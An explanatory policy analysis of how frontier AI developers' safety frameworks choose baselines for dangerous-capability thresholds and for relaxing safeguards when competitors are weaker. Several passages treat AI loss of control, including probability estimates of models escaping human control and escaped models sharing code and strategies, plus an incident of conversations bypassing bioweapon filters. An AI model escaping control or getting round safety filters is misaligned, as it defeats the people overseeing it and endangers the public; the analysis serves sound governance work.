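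The Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to what a model can do against "hardened" systems, a baseline that can drift the other way. If defenders use AI to improve their security, a model needs more skill to break into a hardened system, so the threshold rises. This makes some sense, because a skill that no longer gets past anyone's defences is less dangerous. But the same label would then stand for different levels of ability in different years, so tracking how fast models improve would require another measure.

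OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the "foundation" of its approach and says the new one applies relevant parts of it. The new framework keeps the 2021 baseline for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its levels for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, OpenAI compares the model with expert humans rather than with a 2024 baseline.

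Dating the baseline would add little for some loss-of-control risks. Nobody can lose control of an AI system that doesn't exist, so the risk without AI is zero and the marginal risk from that baseline equals the absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But the loss-of-control levels also cover self-improvement, for which the older framework uses a 2024 baseline. The comparison with humans is fixed only if the humans work without AI, because an expert who gets better AI help each year is also a moving baseline.

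### When the date stops applying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which uses the term "risk creep", separates two decisions. A company first decides whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the company's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A company that uses a fixed baseline for the first decision may not use one for the second.

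OpenAI's framework uses a dated baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and an undated one to decide how much protection is enough. It judges danger by comparison with the tools available in 2021. After a model crosses a threshold, an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments" in the current market. This second baseline includes only other companies' models, which partly answers Koessler and colleagues' question about whose systems belong in the baseline.

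Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the increase in risk over competitors' models is small, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

In the laboratory example, a company could find a gain of 30 points over 2021, declare the model dangerous, and then decide that light safeguards are enough because the open-weight model is nearly as helpful. The fixed baseline would still have been useful, because the company would have recorded that the model was dangerous and would have had to explain its choice of safeguards. If it had used the open-weight model as the baseline from the start, it would have found a gain of only 6 points and might never have discussed safeguards.

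### "Net new" with and without other AI models

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) without access to the most advanced AI. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria.

Meta also looks for "net new" outcomes, but with a different baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' most advanced models. Suppose three companies, one after another, release models that can help a novice make a known toxin. If nobody could have done this with the tools of 2021, OpenAI would call the harm net new for all three models, while Meta would call it net new only for the first.

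Williams and colleagues quote the stricter wording of Meta's Critical level, which requires that the harmful event would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose Meta and another company release equally capable models on the same day, and each model could enable the event by itself. Meta could say that its model isn't necessary because attackers could use the other one, and the other company could make the same argument. Neither model would be Critical, even though the event was impossible the day before. Each of Parfit's torturers had the same excuse, that the victims would suffer just as much without him.

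Withholding one of the two models would achieve little if the other stayed available, but the two companies could prevent the harm by withholding both. Meta's wording gives neither company a reason to try. If Meta assessed its model before the competitor released anything, it would reach the opposite verdict. Williams and colleagues find it unclear exactly how Meta applies the test.

Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Chen and Alaga worry about this kind of baseline, but Microsoft does state which baseline it uses, as they recommend. Amazon asks whether a model gives a "material" uplift beyond other public research or existing tools. Williams and colleagues think those tools might include other AI models, but Amazon's wording doesn't make this clear. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published these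 frameworks in February 2025.

### Anthropic's footnote

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline in its initial assessment of a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In Version 3.4 (2026), the year 2023 appears in a footnote to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

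A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with an example, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Without the date, the first model that could replace the specialist would cross the threshold, but the second might not, because a team without the second model could use the first instead of recruiting a specialist.

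Anthropic gives the year only as an example, so it could use another without contradicting its policy. The chosen year includes GPT-4 and other strong models of 2023, so the comparison leaves out whatever help they already gave. OpenAI counts that help because its baseline is two years older. Both baselines fit Chen and Alaga's idea of a pre-AI baseline, but they differed by 6 points in the laboratory example.

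Anthropic gives no year in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. The missing date is less important because the safeguards have a fixed baseline. Anthropic has promised to keep or improve its existing protections against this danger, including filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers.

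A promise like this can keep protection from gradually loosening, but the danger can still grow. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests lets through 10 out of 1,000. If the next model is more capable, those 10 answers may do more harm. If people send 5,000 such requests the following year, the same filter lets through 50.

Anthropic's approach to total risk has also changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to version 3.4, that approach aimed to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society, and that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the world could be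 less safe. It recommends strict measures for the industry but doesn't promise to follow all of them alone.

The new policy does provide a way to track total risk, because it requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the reports aim to be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little marginal risk. If each report used the same scale, outsiders could see how risk changed over several years. Reports that each called the risk "low" would be much less useful, because the meaning of "low" could shift with the writers' expectations.

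### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a likely cause.

The normal rate is the rate of progress without significant AI contributions to AI research. Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect under those conditions and the fastest rate it has observed under them over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be twice as fast as both, and it must be plausible that much of the increase comes from automated research rather than more staff or computing power. This baseline is fixed, but it is tied to a described state instead of a year.

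Anthropic explains the arithmetic with an example. Suppose that, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Twice that rate means two normal years of progress in one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

So doubling the rate would take an 81-fold increase in a year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress.

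A threshold measured against a moving baseline would be much easier to stay under. If progress got 40% faster every year, a company that compared each year only with the one before would never see the rate double, so it would never issue a warning. Compared with the original rate, however, progress would be 1.96 times as fast after two years and 2.74 times after three.

The weak point of Anthropic's test is deciding when AI contributions became significant, because AI already helped with some research before anyone thought of it as automation. Suppose the normal annual increase is 9-fold, but a company mistakenly includes years in which AI made progress one and a half times as fast. Its "normal" increase would then be 27-fold ($9^{1.5} = 27$), and doubling that rate would require a 729-fold increase ($27^2 = 729$) instead of an 81-fold one. The company could keep its baseline fixed and still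 recognize the acceleration far too late.

OpenAI avoids that problem by using 2024 as its baseline, although its researchers could already use language models then, so the baseline includes some help from AI. Its Critical threshold requires a fivefold increase in speed, while Anthropic's requires a twofold increase. Twice a fast rate can be more than five times a slow one, so any comparison of the two policies has to account for both the multiple and the starting point.

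Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. The company has good reason to improve a threshold as it learns more about measuring progress. But if it updates the threshold around the time models approach it, outsiders also need to see the result under the old wording.

The table compares the main baselines in these policies.

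| Policy and subject | Compared with | Fixed or moving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, help with known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, 2025, AI self-improvement | Researchers or progress in 2024 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, 2025, cyberattacks at the High level | "Existing bottlenecks" | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 2026, novel chemical or biological weapons | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | Fixed if Anthropic follows the example |
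| Anthropic, 2026, speed of AI progress | Progress without significant AI contributions | Fixed |
| Meta, 2025, "net new" outcomes | Existing tools, including other advanced models | Moving |
| Microsoft, 2025, added capability | Current tools, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Amazon, 2025, added capability | Public research or existing tools | Moving, but unclear whether it includes AI |

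### A pre-AI baseline in California law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, includes a comparison of this kind. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk excludes information from a model if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a competitor's chatbot.

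This is a pre-AI baseline without a date. A new textbook can change it directly, but a new model could do so only if people publish what it writes. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is, on a literal reading, a source other than a foundation model, so the answer could become part of the baseline.

The exclusion covers only information. A model that plans and carries out a cyberattack does more than provide information found in a manual, so a developer can't exclude that risk because the manual exists. The law also doesn't require California's approval before a release. The baseline affects which risks a developer must address in its published framework, so using the wrong one would leave a gap in the framework but wouldn't necessarily let a dangerous model onto the market.

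OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law. The framework's 2021 baseline is slightly stricter because it excludes everything published later, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What each kind of baseline costs

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all the companies in the table, gives arguments against both kinds of baseline. Besides the handicap to careful developers described earlier, it objects that companies may be unable to keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide standards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

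Changes unrelated to AI can make a comparison with 2021 overstate or understate AI's effect. Suppose that cheaper laboratory equipment alone would have raised the novices' success rate from 10% in 2021 to 20% today. The company would still find a gain of 30 points over 2021, but only 20 of them would come from AI. If suppliers of dangerous materials had instead become more careful, novices might succeed only 5% of the time today without AI and 25% with the model. The comparison with 2021 would then show a gain of 15 points, although AI had added 20.

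A company can correct for this by comparing its model with current non-AI tools. The baseline then includes new laboratory equipment but not earlier AI models. California's exclusion works in much the same way. Tools and people that AI hasn't already affected are hard to find, and they get harder to find every year.

The competitive handicap is a more serious objection, but it comes mostly from the safeguards. Testing a model against the tools of 2021 takes some money and time, whereas refusing customers' requests or delaying a release can lose business to competitors. A company that fears the handicap could still publish the comparison and argue openly for lighter safeguards. It might not want to, because a published gain of 30 points could worry customers and attract regulators' attention, but that is hardly a reason for the public to prefer not to know about the gain.

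Small developers have a better complaint about fixed baselines. A few years from now, a university might release a modest model that is weaker than dozens of free ones but still helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did. If the university had to install the same safeguards as the largest companies, it would spend a lot to protect almost nobody. A fixed baseline is good for detecting that the world has become more dangerous, but it doesn't help much in identifying which of many similar models is responsible.

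With a moving baseline, the Forum fears risk creep, and also that an irresponsible company could release a dangerous model and shift the baseline for everyone. In the laboratory example, the release of one open-weight model might raise the comparison group's success rate from 16% to 34% overnight. A model that reached 40% would then no longer need the strong safeguards it had needed the day before, even if its developer had done nothing to increase the danger.

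The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information to make this possible. This commitment would stop one company from falling behind the rest. But if several large companies weakened their standards at the same time, it would let everyone else follow.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the question as unsettled. It contrasts AI developers, who use many different baselines, with mature industries such as those that run safety-critical equipment, most of which judge risk against a stable one. It also repeats Chen and Alaga's warning about risk creep. Researchers were still describing inconsistent practices ten months after the Forum called for more consistency in June 2025.

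### Changing a date without losing the record

Even a fixed baseline lasts only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Mowshowitz concludes that readers mainly have to trust the company, because it can change the policy at any time. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company was still using the framework in September to classify its model Astra.

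Companies may have good reasons to choose a later baseline year, since fewer people will remember how to work with the tools of 2021 and some of those tools will disappear. But replacing 2021 with 2026 would remove five years of AI progress from the comparison at once. A company that did this every five years would still have a moving baseline, though it would move less often.

Statistical offices solve a similar problem when they change the base year of a price index. They link the old series to the new one so that people can still calculate how much prices have risen since 1970. AI companies could do the same by testing one model against both baselines before dropping the old baseline. In the laboratory example, the company would publish a gain of 30 points over the 2021 baseline and 6 points over today's best open-weight model. Later models would need only the new comparison, and readers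 could add 24 points to estimate the total gain since 2021.

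## Clauses that relax safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

Some frameworks contain a clause that allows a company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones, on the argument that this adds little risk. Such a clause can apply even when the company judges danger against the tools available in 2021.

At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 left room to relax their safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones, according to a study by Williams and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research institute. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Their closest parallel is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work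 with the same virus. Unlike AI companies, though, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

### From emergency provision to general exception

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. This exception was for self-defence, and its justification depended on AI being useful against the danger rather than on looser restrictions adding little risk.

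In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to act. The other developer only had to be "on track to imminently pass" the threshold, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards before the other model existed.

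Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision that lets it reduce protection against theft for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with others when deciding whether it is dangerous at all.

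According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare themselves with open models when choosing security measures. It is less clear whether companies may do the same when choosing measures against other harms.

### OpenAI's conditions

Before adjusting its safeguards in an area, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it makes the change, it must acknowledge it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

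OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's in order to avoid a race to the bottom, and this would partly work. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards still depends on how weak the least careful developer's are. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, three companies with OpenAI's rule are at 80, 85 and 90, and a fourth developer releases a model at 40. The three could all drop to 41, but none could go lower in response to the others. If a fifth developer then released a model at 20, they could all drop to 21.

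The condition about overall risk therefore matters most. Strictly applied, it could rule out most of that fall. But OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase, and it measures the increase from a starting point that already includes the rival's model. It recognises that the rival may have raised "the baseline risk of severe harm".

### What a company would have to find out

Williams and colleagues divide the judgement into three steps, and a company can go wrong at each.

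A company invoking such a clause has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely on public documents that exaggerate the model's performance or describe tests that aren't comparable with the company's own. AI companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, and doing so here would help.

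To use such a clause, a company must establish that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Some of those safeguards may be secret, and others may have no visible effect on the model's behavior. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

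Finally, the company has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. To do that, it has to define an acceptable increase in risk and estimate which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding it. The frameworks don't explain how the companies would carry out any of the three steps.

Competitive pressure could bias all these judgements in the same direction, and even honest mistakes can spread. Suppose ten developers each assess the same rival, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer is wrong is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Once that developer has relaxed its safeguards, there really is a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and the other nine can cite it as grounds for relaxing their own.

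### When misuse would stay the same

Even if a developer correctly judges that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, relaxing its own may still cause harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for relaxing safeguards to be harmless, and they doubt each one.

| Condition | What must be true | Their judgement |
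|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People who want to do harm know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it easily | Questionable |
| No complementarity | Using both models gives them no more help than using one | Unlikely |

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a well-guarded model after an equally capable but poorly guarded rival appears. Thirty don't realise that the rival would help them, perhaps because nobody has publicised what it can do. Another ten know but can't get it running, which is more likely if they have to download and operate it themselves. The other sixty switch. The first company's safeguards still stop forty people, who would get dangerous help if the company removed those safeguards.

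The sixty who switched might benefit too, because one model may be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it. Someone with free use of both could do things they couldn't do with either model alone. Williams and colleagues therefore think the last condition is the least likely to hold.

Over time, more people can learn about a rival's model, and switching to it can become easier as people write simpler software for running downloaded models. The argument for relaxing safeguards may therefore be weak in the week after the rival's release and much stronger a year later.

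### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because nobody goes looking for them. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that offer bad medical advice, assist suicide attempts or worsen a user's mental illness. If a chatbot seriously misleads one user in 10,000 and has a million users, it misleads 100 people. If a second company with a million different users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot misleads another 100.

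Loss of control is similar. Suppose a rival's model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a company's own model would carry the same chance without strong safeguards. The chance that at least one escapes is

$$P(A \cup B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A \cap B).$$

If two companies' models each have a 1% chance of escaping, and the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one escape is $0.01+0.01-0.0001$, or 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. If strong safeguards would cut the second model's chance to 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%. By relaxing those safeguards to match its rival's, the second company would raise the total from about 1.1% to almost 2%, even though its model would be no more likely to escape than the one already in use.

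Treating the two escapes as independent is a simplification. If both models had the same flaw and always escaped together, the second would add nothing to the chance of an escape and the total would stay at 1%, though two escaped models could do more harm than one. Williams and colleagues also suggest that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. In that case the total could rise above 2%.

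### Sudden and gradual erosion

Standards could fall quickly in a race to the bottom, where one developer abandons its safeguards and the rest follow to avoid losing business. They could also fall gradually through what Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many companies make small reductions that each look reasonable.

Suppose six companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year and block 99% of them, so that 60 requests get through in total. One company then starts to block only 50%. If the other five keep blocking 99% and nobody switches models, 550 requests get through. If the five lower their own rates to 51%, 2,950 get through, and most of the increase comes from those five.

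If people could switch freely, however, everyone with a dangerous request would go to the weakest model, which would answer 3,000 of the 6,000 requests whether or not the other companies kept their safeguards. The dispute about these clauses therefore depends heavily on how many would-be attackers actually switch, which may differ between lone amateurs and organised groups.

In the gradual version, each of the six companies blocks one percentage point less every year. No single decision lets through more than ten extra requests, but after five years the total let through by all six has grown from 60 to 360. A sudden collapse would be conspicuous, and a government might step in. Gradual erosion is less likely to provoke a quick public reaction, and noticing it requires someone to add up the total.

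### The case for relaxing safeguards

Safeguards cost money, take staff time, and can delay a release. They also block some legitimate users, such as a biologist whose question resembles a dangerous one. If determined attackers can easily use another model, a company may accept these drawbacks without making anyone noticeably safer. It could instead spend the money on research or on detecting attacks. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason to relax safeguards, but Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about it too.

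Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that a careful company's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This argument is broader than the claim that a company adds little risk, since it could justify a model that added a lot if the company's presence among the leaders was valuable enough. Measuring marginal risk can't settle whether that presence is so valuable, and companies have an obvious interest in believing it is.

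Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their safeguards strict. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions prepare a company for later regulation. Relaxing safeguards could also create legal liability, because a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

They compare this to the case of a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, much as each of Parfit's torturers could say that his victims would have been in pain without him. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

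### Anthropic reverses the default

Anthropic's earlier policy started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Version 3 took effect in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it starts from a lower level for future models, and Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition is met, and in that case the lower level now applies.

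The change applies to the safeguards that more capable models will need. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever others do. It also makes three commitments about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
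| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

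Because of the word "all" in the second row, that commitment doesn't apply if four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth doesn't. The first doesn't apply either, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead. One careless company can therefore release Anthropic from its promise to delay, although the third commitment would still push Anthropic to copy good safeguards from the other four.

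Anthropic said an April revision to the policy clarified that it could pause in any circumstances, even when the policy didn't require it. The commitments set a minimum for when it will delay.

### Excuse or honesty

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, particularly because Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but they came to see it more favourably. They think that if Anthropic had kept that commitment, it would have either fallen behind or used its escape clause. Using the clause would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". They prefer a company that openly drops a promise it probably wouldn't keep.

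They still expect a downside. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and a report that justifies the release despite an unacceptable risk won't have the same effect. Other companies could also cite Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own commitments, without adopting its new disclosures.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that one original goal of such policies was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. But a promise to meet an absolute standard can also distort the measurements. Williams and Freund report that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

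In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned unilateral commitments among his criticisms of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed costly choices the company had made, including very aggressive filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive. They show that Anthropic sometimes acts without waiting for competitors, but Calvin's complaint was about what the company has promised to do, and its past restraint is only moderately good evidence of how it will act when more money is at stake.

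### Whether the overall rating changes anything

Anthropic's main replacement for the old commitment is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so comparing itself with competitors isn't enough.

No rating by itself obliges Anthropic to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the benefits justify the risks. A high overall level does change the procedure. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, it must publish:

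- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. The policy doesn't define "major role". These rules make it harder to use marginal risk as an excuse, but they also give the company a reason to conclude that overall risk is low, because that conclusion lets it avoid the extra scrutiny.

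A risk rating can reveal little on its own, as Anthropic's August 2026 report shows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, explains that the report covered the company's models as of 15 July, including one used only internally that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A reader who looked only for ratings above "low" would have found none and missed two changes. The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document. Automated research was also rated "low", but Anthropic seemed less confident in that rating because models had become too capable for its best tests.

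Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating after discovering that 133 million of its contractors' conversations with its models had bypassed its filters for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of February's risk from "very low" to "low" as a result. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap in filtering had increased real-world risk, but it now thought similar unknown problems were more likely. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, though the new rating came too late to influence decisions made in February.

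METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that February's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed that this risk had been low in July. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

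Anthropic uses that threshold to define "highly capable" models, on which its promises to delay depend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't reached the threshold. Whether the promises to delay apply may now depend mostly on what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

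Soon afterwards, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no incident had prompted it.

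Amodei put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. This is a substantial loss, but Anthropic was willing to accept it without waiting for its competitors. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, including those of competitors.

### Has a company used one of these clauses?

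Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company publicly invoking such a clause. In February 2026 and again in July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others pressed ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". This suggests that Anthropic hadn't needed its old exception, although the company doesn't say so directly.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. Meta could apply its comparison with other models without announcing it, because the comparison can keep a model below the Critical level from the start, leaving no stricter safeguards to relax.

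## Judging a new model against the developer's previous model

A company can use its own previous model, rather than a careless competitor's, as a convenient comparison for a new one. It has already tested and released the previous model and watched it in use. If the new model does about as well on dangerous tasks as the old one, the company can argue that the old safeguards are still good enough and that it would learn little from a full assessment.

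A full assessment takes much longer than rerunning the previous model's tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company aimed to finish its most thorough tests and decide what to do about the results within about a month. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a month of testing would take up about half the time between them.

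Relative results are also easier to interpret. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises, nobody knows how many real attacks that implies. If its predecessor solved 29% and a year of public use brought no serious attacks, testers have some evidence that the new model won't bring them either. Some errors also cancel out, because an exercise that is easier than real hacking is easier for both models. But if the developer misjudged the old model, the comparison carries that mistake over to the new one. A year without serious attacks might mean that the old model was safe, or that attackers were slow to try it.

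In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its results with those of the earlier version and of rival models. Both versions had the same name, so users couldn't tell from the name how much had changed. The tests could give outsiders some idea of the change, but they couldn't show whether the earlier version had been safe enough to serve as a standard.

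### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answers

In *MARIA*, Jieshan Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue for relative assessment. They begin with four reasons why evaluators may have no correct answers to check a system against. Some answers are unknowable, such as what a detained defendant would have done if a judge had granted bail. Some come late, as when a supplier's fraud surfaces years after an organisation approved the supplier. Others cost too much to collect. Finally, some organisations could collect the answers but would rather not, for example because the results might embarrass their staff.

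The researchers therefore measure only a difference:

$$MR = R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{baseline}}.$$

Here $MR$ is the marginal risk, and each $R$ is a list of risks, including safety, security, fairness and cost. The evaluator compares what the two systems do, without calculating either $R$. For example, she may check how consistently each answers the same question, how well each performs on standard tasks, or which one wins when they try to persuade each other.

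In their example, two people score every application that an organisation receives, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with an AI system. Nobody knows which past applications deserved to succeed, so the researchers assume that the human pair carries tolerable risk and ask whether the new arrangement is riskier.

The assumption that an existing process carries tolerable risk is reasonable for one that has run for years, although the researchers admit that people often accept such processes only because nothing has gone badly wrong or nothing better exists. The assumption is harder to defend when an organisation later replaces its AI system with a newer one, because the existing process is then a person working with the first AI system, an arrangement that may have been in use for only a few months. *MARIA* allows several baselines,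 including people working without AI, and asks evaluators to report the difference from each. An organisation could therefore keep the pair of people working without AI as a baseline in every comparison, provided that it had kept their results or some people still did the work unaided.

Under this method, one system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the measures stay the same and the measurements are accurate, this rule prevents drift, because when B beats A and C beats B, C must also beat A.

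But evaluators may choose different measures for different comparisons, and then the guarantee disappears. Take three systems with these scores out of 100:

| System | Consistency | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 92 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 65 |

An evaluator who looks only at consistency prefers B to A. A second evaluator, who looks only at agreement with reviewers, then prefers C to B. Both have followed the rule, but the organisation ends up with C, which is worse than A on both measures. Using the same measures throughout would have prevented this, even if nobody knew the right answers.

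Chen and colleagues warn that comparisons based on agreement may be invalid if one system has learned from the other's data. This can happen with successive models from one developer, because the developer can use an older model to write or grade training material for a newer one. If the two models then give the same answers, they may be making the same mistakes.

### Counting from the last full assessment

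Anthropic tried to get the speed of relative testing without letting small capability gains add up. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic gave models a quick preliminary assessment to check whether they were "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment, even if others had been released in between. If a model wasn't, the policy required no further testing.

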